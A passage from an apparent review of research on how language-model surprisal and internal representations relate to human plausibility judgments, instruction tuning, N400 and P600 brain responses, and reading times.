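GPT-3 gave "glasses" a lower probability than "shirt" (p = 0.003). RoBERTa's probabilities distinguished only the usual object from the unusual one. GPT-3's result counts against the strongest form of Glenberg and Robertson's argument, because GPT-3 learned the distinction from text alone. The result is also the opposite of what we would expect from a model relying only on relatedness.

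With only eighteen scenarios, the study may have missed small effects. The models are also harder to compare because Jones and colleagues summed the surprisal of an object's tokens for GPT-3 but averaged it for BERT and RoBERTa, and averaging can distort scores for objects with several tokens. They reported average differences but not in how many scenarios GPT-3 preferred the possible object, so we don't know how consistent its preference was.

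Jones and colleagues also asked how well surprisal accounts for people's judgments. In data from 123 students who rated how much sense the sentences made, GPT-3's surprisal explained 13% of the variation between the possible and impossible versions. Which version a student had read explained 34%, and it improved the prediction even when surprisal was already included. The researchers concluded that people use more than patterns of wording.

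A test of one model from 2020 is not enough to support that conclusion. Jones and colleagues expect more powerful models to narrow the gap, and say the results don't show that physical experience is what GPT-3 lacked. Earlier work by Johns and Jones, which they describe, does give that explanation some support. Adding people's ratings of perceptual features to word vectors was enough to put the towel, the shirt and the glasses in the same order as people did.

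### Shades of impossibility

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, divided events more finely and reached a more favorable conclusion about probabilities. They compared four categories, which *Is This Just Fantasy?* illustrates with ways to chill a drink:

| Category | Chilling a drink using | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | ice | Common in the real world |
| Improbable | snow | Possible but uncommon |
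| Impossible | fire | Breaks a law of nature |
| Inconceivable | yesterday | Makes no sense in any possible world |

Surprisal rose in the expected order, from improbable to impossible to inconceivable events. During training, a model with 7 billion parameters first learned to distinguish inconceivable events from the others. It then learned to distinguish probable from impossible events, then probable from improbable ones, and finally improbable from impossible ones. Young children also have trouble with that last distinction. Model size made no substantial difference.

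Hu, Sosa and Ullman estimated that descriptions from the four categories are about equally frequent in large collections of text. A model is therefore unlikely to separate the categories simply because some descriptions appeared more often in its training data.

The two papers use "impossible" differently, which hides how sharply their results seem to conflict. By the definitions in *Shades of Zero*, a medication that discovers a cure is inconceivable, because discovering requires a living being. The pair "guest" and "medication" therefore compares an improbable event with an inconceivable one. Models in *Shades of Zero* learned to separate inconceivable events earliest, yet every model in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* did worst on this pair.

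The materials explain most of the conflict:

| Materials | Possible / impossible | Is the possible event typical? | Which word is more related? | Do probabilities favor the possible event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kauf and colleagues' swaps | The teacher bought the laptop / the reverse | Yes | Neither, the words are the same | Nearly always |
| Object use | shirt / glasses | No | Neither | On average, in GPT-3 only |
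| *Shades of Zero* | snow / fire or yesterday | No | Not set against possibility | On average |
| Crossed English set | guest / medication | No | The impossible word | In about a third of pairs |

"Yesterday" has little to do with chilling drinks, and "sigh", from a sentence about baking a cake inside one, has little to do with cakes. Three things can lower the probability a model gives such words: they are off topic, they rarely follow "using" or "inside a", and the event makes no sense. "Fire" is obviously related to temperature, so the result for physically impossible events is harder to dismiss in this way and more interesting. The crossed set was the only one in which relatedness favored the wrong answer throughout.

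### Directions inside the model

Despite their low accuracy on the crossed set, the models may represent possibility internally. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues looked for signs of this in the numbers at each layer, as Kauf and colleagues had done, but with a simpler method and broader tests.

The method starts with a pair of sentences that differ in category, such as an improbable and an impossible one. The researchers feed each to the model separately, and at a chosen layer they record the numbers for the full stop at the end, r₊ and r₋. They subtract one list from the other and average the differences over many pairs:

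v̄ = average of (r₊ − r₋)

The result, v̄, is a direction from one category to the other. For a new pair, the researchers multiply each sentence's numbers by the matching numbers in v̄ and add up the products. The sentence with the larger total counts as the more possible one. Real lists have thousands of numbers, but in a two-number example where v̄ is (2, −1), a sentence represented as (3, 1) would score 5 and one represented as (1, 2) would score 0.

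Lepori and colleagues built the directions from the *Shades of Zero* sentences, then tested them on three other sets, including the swaps from Kauf and colleagues and the sentences from Vega-Mendoza and colleagues. In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions matched or outperformed sentence probabilities on every distinction, sometimes by a wide margin.

They reported separate results for pairs designed to mislead, such as "The scientific research was funded by the traveler" and the same sentence with "microscope". The probabilities were again higher for the impossible sentence, like the one with "microscope", more often than not, while the internal directions reliably favored the possible one. Both methods did well on the example with the teacher and the laptop.

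These directions came from sentences about sighs and freezers, so they had to generalize to animacy violations with quite different words. The smaller models did less well, and their probabilities separated probable from inconceivable events better than their directions did. This suggests that they had no single direction for both abstract nouns in the wrong place and inanimate things in roles that require living ones.

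The method has two advantages over sentence probability. The researchers use labeled examples to choose the direction, so they can ignore relatedness even if it strongly affects the rest of the representation. They also take the measurement at the full stop, after the model has processed "microscope", whereas the probability of "microscope" depends only on the words before it. A model could therefore predict a related word and still represent the sentence as nonsensical afterwards. That would reconcile the two sets of results, and it resembles what Lee and colleagues found for argument roles in GPT-2.

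Lepori and colleagues found some evidence that the directions affect what models write. They added them to the internal numbers of two models during text generation. Gemma 2 normally completes "Someone fed the child with a" with phrases such as "spoon" or "bottle of milk". With the direction for impossible events added, it wrote "new song", "video game" and "snake". The effect was unreliable. With the direction for inconceivable events added, Llama 3.2 still had someone hit the ball with a "bat". The researchers compared the results only with the unaltered models' output, not with the effect of an equally large change in a random direction, which might also produce odd sentences.

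The directions also predicted how people sort events. Lepori and colleagues used three of them to estimate what share of participants would call an event possible, fitting the estimate each time to all the other sentences in the set. For comparison, they made the same estimate from sentence probability. These are examples they chose, using Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters:

| Someone is about to | People who said "possible" | Estimate from directions | Estimate from probability |
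|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Sentence probability barely changes between five hours and five years. The three directions did better than sentence probability, which supplied only one number per sentence to their three. They also did better than three random directions, so the extra numbers don't explain the whole advantage.

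It is less clear what the directions represent. The direction between probable and improbable events correlated closely with people's ratings of how likely the events were. The direction between impossible and inconceivable events correlated with how easily people could picture a sentence, and with how much it made them think of physical objects and places. Lepori and colleagues suggest that people, too, may use imagination to separate the impossible from the inconceivable, since they can picture a frog appearing out of nothing but not a cake baking inside a sigh. Nobody has tested this in people, and the second correlation could also come from the materials, because words like "sigh" and "yesterday" are hard to picture even in a sensible sentence.

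## Do the results change when a model is asked for a judgement or trained as an assistant?

Most results on plausibility come from comparing probabilities in base models. People who use an assistant ask it questions instead, and its developers have trained it further to answer them. Either difference could change the results.

To measure probabilities, a researcher compares the total log-probabilities of "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". To prompt the model, the researcher shows it both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, asks which is more plausible, and requests "1" or "2" as the answer. In an invented example, the sentences have log-probabilities of −31 and −34, so the model passes the first test, but after the question it gives "1" a probability of 0.45 and "2" a probability of 0.55, so it fails the second.

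Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared direct probability measurements with prompting on the 395 DTFit pairs. They tested three sizes of Flan-T5, from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families. For the direct measurement, they compared the probabilities of the two words in each pair, such as "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the". They also asked the models which word was more likely to come next, using three different prompts that included the sentence fragment, and gave each prompt with the options in both orders.

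Direct measurement nearly always did best across these pairs and further tests of word prediction and grammar. The GPT-3.5 models were a partial exception, doing relatively well on the plausibility pairs with one of the prompts. Hu and Levy also found that the two methods' results correlated less when the task and its prompt were further from plain word prediction. They conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt doesn't show that a model lacks the relevant knowledge.

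Measuring a model's probabilities directly can also give worse results than asking it for a judgement. When Hu and Levy gave one GPT-3.5 model pairs of Mandarin sentences, its probabilities favored the better sentence in about 60% of pairs and its answers in about 80%. They suspect that a model built mainly for English needed more Chinese text before it could score a Chinese sentence well.

### One model, five scores

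Hu and Levy's prompts were about likely words, which is not quite the same as likely events. In their 2024 study, Kauf and colleagues asked about plausibility itself, using Mistral, Falcon and MPT in base and instruction-tuned versions. Falcon and MPT performed at chance with every prompt, although their probabilities favored the plausible sentence in most pairs. Mistral's results on the unlikely swaps, such as the nanny and the boy, depended heavily on the method:

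| Method | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the sentences' probabilities | 82% | 73% |
| Show both sentences and ask which is more plausible | 63% | 84% |
| Ask for a rating of each sentence from 1 to 7 | 46% | 61% |
| Define plausibility, then ask "Yes" or "No" about each sentence | 50% | 50% |
| Ask "Yes" or "No" about each sentence, with no definition | 14% | 46% |

Guessing would give 50% on the first two rows but 25% on the last, where the model has to answer correctly for both sentences. A model that answers "Yes" every time scores zero on that row, even if it gives "Yes" a much higher probability for the sensible sentence than for the other one.

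The highest score in the table comes from a prompt, so probabilities don't set an upper limit on what a model can do. Hu and Levy had suggested treating a model's probabilities as its competence and its answers as its performance, following the distinction in linguistics between what speakers know and what they do on a given occasion. The tuned version of Mistral doesn't fit that scheme well, because its answers were better than its probabilities. A sentence's probability depends on word frequency and other factors besides plausibility, whereas a question can direct the model to plausibility alone. But the question that worked for Mistral failed for the other two models, so a researcher can't know in advance that it will work.

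### Task demands

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) explain such gaps with an idea from research on children. Babies of six to nine months look toward an object when they hear its name, long before they can say the name. A test that required them to speak would miss what they know. Hu and Frank call such a requirement a "task demand", meaning a challenge unrelated to the ability being tested. They distinguish demands from difficulty, so turning sums into word problems adds a demand to an arithmetic test, while using larger numbers makes it more difficult.

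To answer the question about the nanny, a model has to interpret the request, compare two sentences and connect its choice to a number. If these demands cause the failures, they should affect the weakest models most. Hu and Frank tested this on 13 open base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They compared a more demanding and a less demanding test in each of four areas: analogies, trick problems, word prediction and grammar. For grammar, the less demanding test compared the probabilities a model gave to two sentences, and the more demanding test asked the model which sentence was more correct.

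The gap between the two tests was generally smaller in larger models, and this trend was statistically reliable in every area except trick problems. The gap also shrank during training. In a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo, direct measurement showed the ability to predict words much earlier in training than prompting did. But the pattern was weak or absent in the Pythia family, and on grammar the Pythia and OLMo models answered at about chance at every size.

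None of the four areas involved plausible events, so applying the argument to Falcon and MPT is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one for models of 7 billion parameters. The argument is a reason not to treat a failed prompt as proof that a model lacks the knowledge, but it doesn't show that a good probability score reflects knowledge of events, since related words and familiar wording can also produce a good score.

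### What tuning does to the probabilities

Training a base model lowers the surprisal of the words that come next. Average surprisal is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each word follows a given context. If "coffee" follows a context 60% of the time and "tea" 40%, the best prediction gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

Instruction tuning has a different goal. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, and many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, receives a score for each (the reward), and becomes more likely to write high-scoring ones. The aim is to maximize the expected reward:

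expected reward = sum over all answers of P(answer) × reward(answer)

Suppose "coffee" receives a reward of 1 and "tea" a reward of 0.9. A model that keeps the original proportions receives 0.96 on average, while one that always writes "coffee" receives 1. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) points out that this objective therefore penalizes a model for giving any probability to answers other than the best one, however common they are in real text.

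In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original probabilities. The optimal new probabilities are then the original ones multiplied by e^(reward/β) and rescaled to add up to 1, where a larger β means a stronger penalty. With a β of 0.05, the odds of "coffee" against "tea" rise from 1.5:1 to about 11:1. The new probabilities no longer estimate how often people write each word. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the objective itself causes this narrowing, which persists even with careful tuning.

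Supervised training on example answers can have a similar effect. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 on making random choices with specified probabilities. The base models were unreliable, and all failed with five options, but the tuned versions were worse. These included the tuned version of Mistral, whose developers describe supervised training without reinforcement learning from human feedback.

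Tuning also affects calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that tuning makes their calibration worse even when accuracy improves. Tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it, so the chat format can also change the probabilities.

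A test based on pairs can give the same result despite a lot of this distortion. Suppose tuning squared every word's probability and rescaled the results. If "award" had been 100 times as likely as "battle" after "The actor won the", it would now be 10,000 times as likely. "Award" would still be more likely, but the difference in surprisal would have doubled from 6.6 to 13.3 bits. Real tuning can also change which word is more likely. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) tested contexts involving numbers and found that the base and chat versions of a model had the same most likely token in only 48% of cases.

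In Kauf and colleagues' pairs, the plausible sentence mostly remained more probable than the implausible one after tuning. The table shows how often it had the higher probability before and after tuning.

| | Impossible swaps | Unlikely swaps | DTFit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 95% → 93% | 82% → 73% | 91% → 93% |
| Falcon | 97% → 94% | 79% → 74% | 92% → 91% |
| MPT | 93% → 93% | 71% → 71% | 93% → 93% |

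Only three of the changes were statistically reliable: Mistral's drop on unlikely swaps, its small gain on DTFit, and Falcon's drop on impossible swaps. Much of the loss came from active sentences, and passive ones were less affected. If tuning had damaged the models' knowledge of events, it would probably have affected both forms similarly, because they describe the same events.

### Do tuned models predict reading times better?

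Tuning could matter more for predicting reading times, which depend on the size of surprisal differences as well as their direction. *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin, 2023) tested 26 models, including seven instruction-tuned ones, and scored them by how much adding surprisal improved the prediction of reading times.

| | Eye-tracking, base → tuned | Self-paced reading, base → tuned |
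|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 10.33 → 8.97 | 6.41 → 7.07 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 9.44 → 9.13 | 5.44 → 5.93 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 8.21 → 8.67 | 4.51 → 5.60 |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 9.08 → 11.18 | 7.61 → 8.54 |
| Falcon, 40 billion | 8.53 → 9.06 | 5.35 → 5.49 |

Tuning improved the fit in eight of these ten comparisons, but the two GPT-3.5 models fitted both sets of reading times worse than the larger GPT-3 model did. Kuribayashi and colleagues still reach a negative conclusion about tuning, based mainly on a different comparison.

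Among base models, those that predict text less accurately tend to fit reading times better. The highest eye-tracking score, 15.65, came from a version of OPT with only 125 million parameters. Tuning made the Llama 2 and Falcon models worse at predicting the texts. For the smallest Llama 2, perplexity (2 raised to the power of the average surprisal) rose from 76 to 153 on the eye-tracking texts. If the tuned model had followed the trend among base models, it would have fit reading times much better after this loss of accuracy. In 32 of 34 comparisons, which also included two measures of uncertainty about the next word, the tuned models fit reading times worse than that trend would imply.

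So a tuned model's surprisal often fits human reading times slightly better than its own base version's, but worse than that of a base model that predicts text equally badly. The comparison with an equally poor predictor is more useful to a researcher choosing a model, because small base models are easy to obtain and fit best. It doesn't show that tuning removed something human-like from a particular model.

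Asking tuned models to continue a sentence with simple grammar or vocabulary generally gave a better fit than asking for complex language, but 448 of 468 prompted results were still below the trend. Kuribayashi and colleagues also asked models to rank the words of a sentence by how hard they are to read, with three worked examples in the prompt. The average correlations between these rankings and reading times ranged from −0.04 to 0.12, compared with 0.16 to 0.32 for the same models' surprisal.

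The evidence from other human data is also mixed. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) compared surprisal with people's judgments of how novel a metaphor is. Tuning improved the match for Llama models on metaphors from existing texts but worsened it in all other cases. Repetition priming was also weaker in Ren and Wang's tuned models than in their base models.

### Asking more recent assistants

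More capable assistants do much better than Falcon and MPT when researchers ask them directly for a judgement. *Uncovering Autoregressive LLM Knowledge of Thematic Fit in Event Representation* had four tuned models rate thematic fit, such as how well "fork" suits the instrument role in eating. In the step-by-step version, before rating the fit, the model listed the noun's properties, the properties the role requires, the roles that would suit the noun, and the matches and mismatches. The table shows correlations with human ratings.

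| Roles rated | Best earlier system | GPT-4 Turbo, asked directly | GPT-4 Turbo, step by step | GPT-4.1, step by step | Llama 3.2 (3 billion), step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Instruments | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Doers and things acted on, 1,444 items | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Several roles, 414 items | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

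People's agreement with one another suggests that correlations can reach at most the mid-0.60s to mid-0.70s, and GPT-4 Turbo came close to that on three of the four sets. The newer GPT-4.1, from April 2025, did worse, partly because it rarely gave very high or very low ratings. Working step by step raised GPT-4 Turbo's correlations on all four sets but lowered Llama's on two, from 0.27 to 0.05 on the last one. In the small models, an irrelevant property in an early step often made the later steps go wrong, which is consistent with Hu and Frank's argument. Because the study did not measure probabilities, it can't show whether the small models had knowledge that their ratings didn't reflect.

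In *STRIVE*, Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) tested finer distinctions in plausibility with sets of four sentences that differ only in who performs the action. In one set, the person catching a soccer ball with their hands on the field is a goalie (clearly plausible), a referee (somewhat plausible), a hockey player (somewhat implausible) or a ballerina (clearly implausible). Eight student researchers in psycholinguistics sorted 120 such sentences into the four categories. Agreement between GPT-5.1 and a student averaged 0.530, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while agreement between two students averaged 0.529. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also met the researchers' standard for agreeing with people about as well as people agree with each other.

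GPT-5.1 ran with high reasoning effort and a long prompt that required it to argue for placing each doer one category higher and one category lower, so its result reflects deliberate judgment rather than a quick expectation about the next word. Language models had also written the sentences, which may have made them easier for another model to classify. Even the best model classified only 57% of the somewhat implausible events correctly, and people's ratings also varied most for those events.

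*Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) tests people and language models on Turkish sentences in which a clause could describe either of two nouns, and only knowledge of the world favors one. People succeed and the models do not. People chose a noun under time pressure, while the models' choice was the completion with the higher average log-probability per token, a measure that can mislead. The models also answered without reasoning first, so the result doesn't directly contradict the one for GPT-5.1.

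### Which models can researchers measure?

To score "The boy tutored the nanny", researchers need the probability of each token in a sentence that the model might never write. They can calculate this for any model whose weights they can download, base or tuned, including the Llama, Mistral, Falcon, Gemma and Qwen models in these experiments. For a model that runs only on a company's computers, they depend on what the company's interface returns, and probabilities for only the model's own output are not enough.

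Researchers can also lose access to a model's probabilities suddenly. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI stopped providing probabilities for arbitrary tokens from one GPT-3.5 model two days before a conference accepted their paper. By the time Kuribayashi and colleagues finished their paper, the GPT-3.5 models they had tested were no longer available, and the newer versions did not offer the probabilities they needed. The studies of GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 relied on the models' written answers.

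Findings from open base models apply only partly to assistants. The 7-billion-parameter models suggest that tuning mostly preserves which of two events is more probable, but not the exact probabilities. None of these studies measured both the sentence probabilities and the answers of a leading assistant. Base models usually give "medication" a higher probability than "guest" as the discoverer of a cure, but this is weak evidence that an assistant would choose the medication if asked which was more likely, because the tuned Mistral's answers could differ greatly from its probabilities. Even a correct answer wouldn't show which word the assistant would favour when writing, because it still chooses each token from a probability distribution.

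## Which human measure do the probabilities resemble most?

No set of probabilities can match every human measure, because the measures give different results. For example, the N400 and cloze answers differ when the waitress and the customer swap roles. Researchers therefore compare surprisal with each measure separately, and the model that fits one measure best may fit another badly.

### Eleven N400 experiments

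In 2020, Michaelov and Bergen ran the sentences from eleven N400 experiments through two recurrent networks. The smaller network had learned from 90 million tokens of text and the larger from a billion. They checked which of the differences that experimenters had found in the N400 also appeared in surprisal. These are the main comparisons, apart from those with "few" and "rarely":

| Original experiment | Example | N400 | Surprisal |
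|---|---|---|---|
| Urbach and Kutas | Prosecutors accuse "defendants" or "sheriffs" | Larger for "sheriffs" | Higher for "sheriffs" |
| Kutas | The pizza was too hot to "eat" (expected) or "chew" (related) | Smallest for expected words, then related, then unrelated | Same order in the larger network; the smaller did not separate related from unrelated |
| Ito and colleagues | A student borrows a "book", "page", "hook" or "sofa" from the library | Smallest for "book", then "page"; "hook" and "sofa" equal | Same order |
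| Osterhout and Mobley | The boat sailed down the river and "sank" or "coughed" | Larger for "coughed" | Higher for "coughed" |
| Osterhout and Mobley | The aunt heard that "she" or "he" had won the lottery | No difference | Higher for "he" |
| Ainsworth-Darnell and colleagues | The chef entrusted the recipe "to carrots" or just "carrots" | No difference | Higher without "to" |
| Kim and Osterhout | The murder had been "witnessed" or "witnessing" | No reliable difference | Higher for "witnessing" |
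| Kim and Osterhout | The cough syrup was "witnessing" | Larger than for either murder sentence | Higher than for either murder sentence |

Surprisal reproduced nearly all the differences that depend on meaning. Most of the mismatches involved grammar, to which surprisal was more sensitive than the N400. For example, "witnessing" is the wrong verb form when the subject is a murder, which cannot witness anything, but this error barely affected the N400. However, surprisal was less sensitive than the N400 to "few" and "rarely".

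Some of these mismatches could come from noise. A model gives a word the same surprisal every time, whereas an average N400 varies with the participants and the recording. A small effect can therefore be reliable in surprisal and undetectable in the N400. Noise is a poor explanation for the mismatch on verb forms, though, because Lee and colleagues also found it in newer models.

### Surprisal, cloze and similarity as predictors of the N400

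*So Cloze yet so Far* analyzed the voltages directly instead of comparing which differences were significant. The recordings came from 334 people at nine laboratories in the United Kingdom. The analysis excluded words that nobody had written in the cloze task, because cloze can't distinguish between them, which would have put it at a disadvantage. It also excluded words missing from any model's vocabulary. This left 15,551 responses to words in 94 sentences.

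In the table, a larger χ² means the predictor improved the regression more. The last two columns show whether each predictor improved a regression that already contained the other. Cloze is on a logarithmic scale, like surprisal.

| Predictor | χ² | Improves on cloze alone? | Does cloze improve on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 40.8 | Yes | No |
| RoBERTa | 37.8 | Yes | No |
| ALBERT | 35.9 | Yes | No |
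| BERT | 30.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Cloze | 29.4 | | |
| GPT-2 XL | 26.3 | No | Yes |
| Transformer-XL | 19.2 | No | Yes |
| Larger recurrent network | 17.3 | No | Yes |
| Smaller recurrent network | 6.4 | No | Yes |

Among models of the same type, the better ones predicted the N400 more closely. Once the regression included surprisal from any of the top three models, adding cloze probability did not reliably improve the fit. But only 30 people had completed each sentence, so the cloze probabilities were coarse and might have predicted the N400 better with more responses.

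In *Strong Prediction*, Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2024) added a third candidate, the similarity between a word and its context. Fifty people read 125 sentence openings, each with one of four endings: the expected word, a related word that also made sense, an unrelated word that also made sense, or an implausible word. For example, "It's hard to admit when one is" ended with "wrong", "incorrect", "lonely" or "screened". The average cloze probability was about 50% for the expected endings, 2.3% for both the related and the unrelated ones, and zero for the implausible ones.

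The researchers measured similarity as the cosine between the average vector of the words in the opening and the vector of the last word, once with GloVe vectors and once with fastText vectors. GPT-3's surprisal predicted the N400 best (χ² = 126.6), followed by people's plausibility ratings (114.5), fastText similarity (49.1), cloze (31.6) and GloVe similarity (30.6). Neither plausibility nor similarity improved the regression once it contained GPT-3's surprisal.

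Michaelov and colleagues conclude that prediction alone may explain effects that psychologists had attributed to several processes, but this depends on what "prediction" means. In these sentences, GPT-3's surprisal had a correlation of 0.85 with people's ratings of implausibility and only −0.33 with cloze probability. Surprisal could therefore fit the N400 because it measures how much sense a word makes.

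People's N400 was almost as small for "incorrect" as for "wrong", while GPT-3's surprisal separated the two kinds of ending more. This difference remained partly unexplained. Adding similarity to the expected word improved the fit slightly, but the improvement was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. The materials also contained no group of words chosen to be closely associated with the context but implausible, which is where prediction and association differ most clearly.

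The N400 doesn't rise in direct proportion to surprisal, either. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Contextual Probability and N400 Amplitude* examined 30 combinations of language models and datasets. In 27 of them, surprisal raised to the power of 0.6 accounted for everything that surprisal and raw probability explained together. On this curve, each additional bit of surprisal adds less than the one before. In the invented bread example, "butter", "bakers" and "socks" have surprisals of 1, 12 and 16 bits, which become 1, 4.4 and 5.3. The gap between "bakers" and "socks" shrinks from 27% to 20% of the gap between "butter" and "socks". For reading times, by contrast, Shain and colleagues found that a linear relationship with surprisal fitted best.

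### The P600

After the N400, the brain sometimes responds to a strange word with a positive voltage at around 600 milliseconds, called the P600. Researchers first linked it to grammatical errors but later found it for errors of meaning too.

Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2025), in *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation*, argue that the P600 should be a better match for surprisal than the N400 is, because it responds to how unexpected a word is and not to association. They illustrate the difference with the story in which John opens the menu:

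| What John did first | Is "menu" expected? | Is it associated with the context? | N400 | P600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entered the restaurant | Yes | Yes | Small | Small |
| Left the restaurant | No | Yes | Small | Large |
| Entered the apartment | No | No | Large | Large |

The P600 results include a correction for overlap, because a large negative voltage can hide a positive one that follows soon after. Surprisal can't match both columns. A model would have to give "menu" the same probability whether John has entered or left the restaurant to match the N400, but a much lower probability after he has left to match the P600.

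Krieger and colleagues tested models on three German experiments and found that surprisal did not consistently fit either the N400 or the P600. Association lowered the surprisal of unexpected words, especially in smaller models. This reproduced part of the N400 pattern, but surprisal still differed between expected words and unexpected, associated ones, whereas the N400 did not. The effect of association also made surprisal a worse match for the P600.

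In an earlier paper, Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) found that surprisal did account for the P600 when a sentence violated a selectional restriction, but not for subtler violations of script knowledge (how events in a familiar setting usually unfold) or for differences of degree. This resembles the results on plausibility, where models detected impossible events more easily than unlikely ones.

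Other findings on the P600 are inconsistent. Krieger and colleagues note that Frank and colleagues found no effect of surprisal in 2015 with older models, but de Varda and colleagues found one with GPT models on the same sentences. In *Distinct social-linguistic processing between humans and large audio-language models* (2025), surprisal from Qwen2-Audio, a model that takes speech as input, predicted voltages between 300 and 600 milliseconds (p = 0.002) but not between 600 and 1,000 (p = 0.23).

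Li and Futrell (2024), in *Decomposition of surprisal*, try to fit both responses by dividing surprisal into two parts:

surprisal = shallow surprisal + deep surprisal

They propose that a reader first forms a rough impression of a word, which can be wrong. Someone who reads that a storyteller turned an incident into an amusing "antidote" may briefly take the word for "anecdote". The probability of each possible impression w depends on the context and on its distance d from the printed word in spelling and meaning:

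P(impression w) ∝ P(w | context) × e^(−λd)

The value λ reflects how closely the reader has examined the word. At zero, the reader's impression of the word depends only on prior expectations, and as λ grows, the impression settles on the printed word. Shallow surprisal measures how far the rough impression has moved from those expectations, and deep surprisal is the rest of the word's surprisal. Li and Futrell link shallow surprisal to the N400 and deep surprisal to the P600.

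In an invented example, "antidote" has a surprisal of 15 bits and "anecdote" has a surprisal of 3. A reader who at first is certain that the word is "anecdote" has a shallow surprisal of 3 bits, so the N400 should be small. The remaining 12 bits come from correcting the mistake, so the P600 should be large.

Li and Futrell used GPT-2's probabilities to predict individual responses in three datasets. Ordinary surprisal predicted the N400 in two datasets and the P600 in none. Shallow surprisal predicted the N400 in all three, and deep surprisal predicted the P600 in two. Deep surprisal did not predict the P600 in the dataset where two nouns swap places, which Li and Futrell attribute to GPT-2's weak response to such swaps.

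The theory explains how a word can produce a small N400 and still cause processing difficulty later. But Li and Futrell chose λ separately for each experiment, picking the value that gave the right pattern, so some of the fit comes from tuning. A stronger test would set λ before looking at the brain data.

### Why does surprisal predict reading times better than cloze?

Nair and Oh compared cloze with surprisal from the smallest GPT-2 on six sets of English reading times. Four came from eye-tracking and two from self-paced reading, in which people press a key to see each new word. Their regressions controlled for word length, position and frequency.

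GPT-2's surprisal predicted all four sets of eye-tracking data better than cloze probability did. Adding surprisal to a regression that already included cloze improved the predictions, but adding cloze to one that already included surprisal did not. The two measures did not differ reliably in how well they predicted self-paced reading times, and neither predicted them very well.

The researchers then removed possible advantages from GPT-2 one at a time, to see whether its fit to reading times would suffer:

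- **Resolution.** GPT-2 can distinguish a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, while a cloze task with 80 people cannot. Nair and Oh drew the same number of words from GPT-2 as there were cloze answers and counted them in the same way.
- **Similar words.** GPT-2 gives "couch" and "sofa" separate probabilities, but people's expectations may depend on features that both words share. Nair and Oh sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into 80 clusters and gave each word the total probability of its cluster.
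- **Rare words.** People may never write a rare word in a cloze task even if they would accept it when reading. Nair and Oh gave every token below about 10 occurrences per million words the same very low probability.

All three changes made GPT-2's fit significantly worse. The resolution result is the most informative because GPT-2, when limited to as few samples as the cloze task, no longer predicted reading times better than cloze did. In one eye-tracking collection, cloze now explained differences that the altered surprisal missed. Much of GPT-2's advantage may therefore come from having the equivalent of unlimited responses, and a cloze task with more participants might narrow the gap.

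The other two results are weaker evidence about people. Each of the 80 clusters contains about 600 of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, so clustering removes much more than the difference between "couch" and "sofa". The results were similar with 1,000 clusters, but each of those still contains about 50 tokens. Nair and Oh accept that surprisal may predict reading times for reasons unrelated to how people predict words, and call for experiments on whether readers' expectations are as finely graded as GPT-2's probabilities.

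They also tried to improve cloze by letting an answer such as "couch" count partly towards "sofa", based on how similar the two words' vectors are. The resulting measure predicted reading times poorly. Adding participants would not solve every problem with cloze either, because people would still have time to reflect before they answer.

### Why do larger models fit reading times worse?

*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) found that larger models predicted text better but agreed less closely with readers. It tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. Several earlier studies of small models had found that better predictions went with closer agreement.

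One study used self-paced reading times from 181 people who read ten stories and eye-tracking data from ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials. In every model family, the smallest model fit both datasets best, and each increase in size made the fit worse, even though the larger models predicted the texts better.

To find out why, Oh and Schuler looked for the types of word for which larger models predicted reading times especially badly. Names stood out, followed by other nouns and adjectives. Larger models gave these words much lower surprisal, but people did not read them correspondingly faster. The difference between the smallest and largest model in a family was typically more than 2 bits, which means the largest assigned these words over four times the probability.

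Low surprisal on these words also distorted predictions for other words. Because larger models give lower surprisal values overall, the regression assigned more reading time to each bit of surprisal. It therefore overestimated reading times for words such as conjunctions and "would", whose surprisal had changed little with model size.

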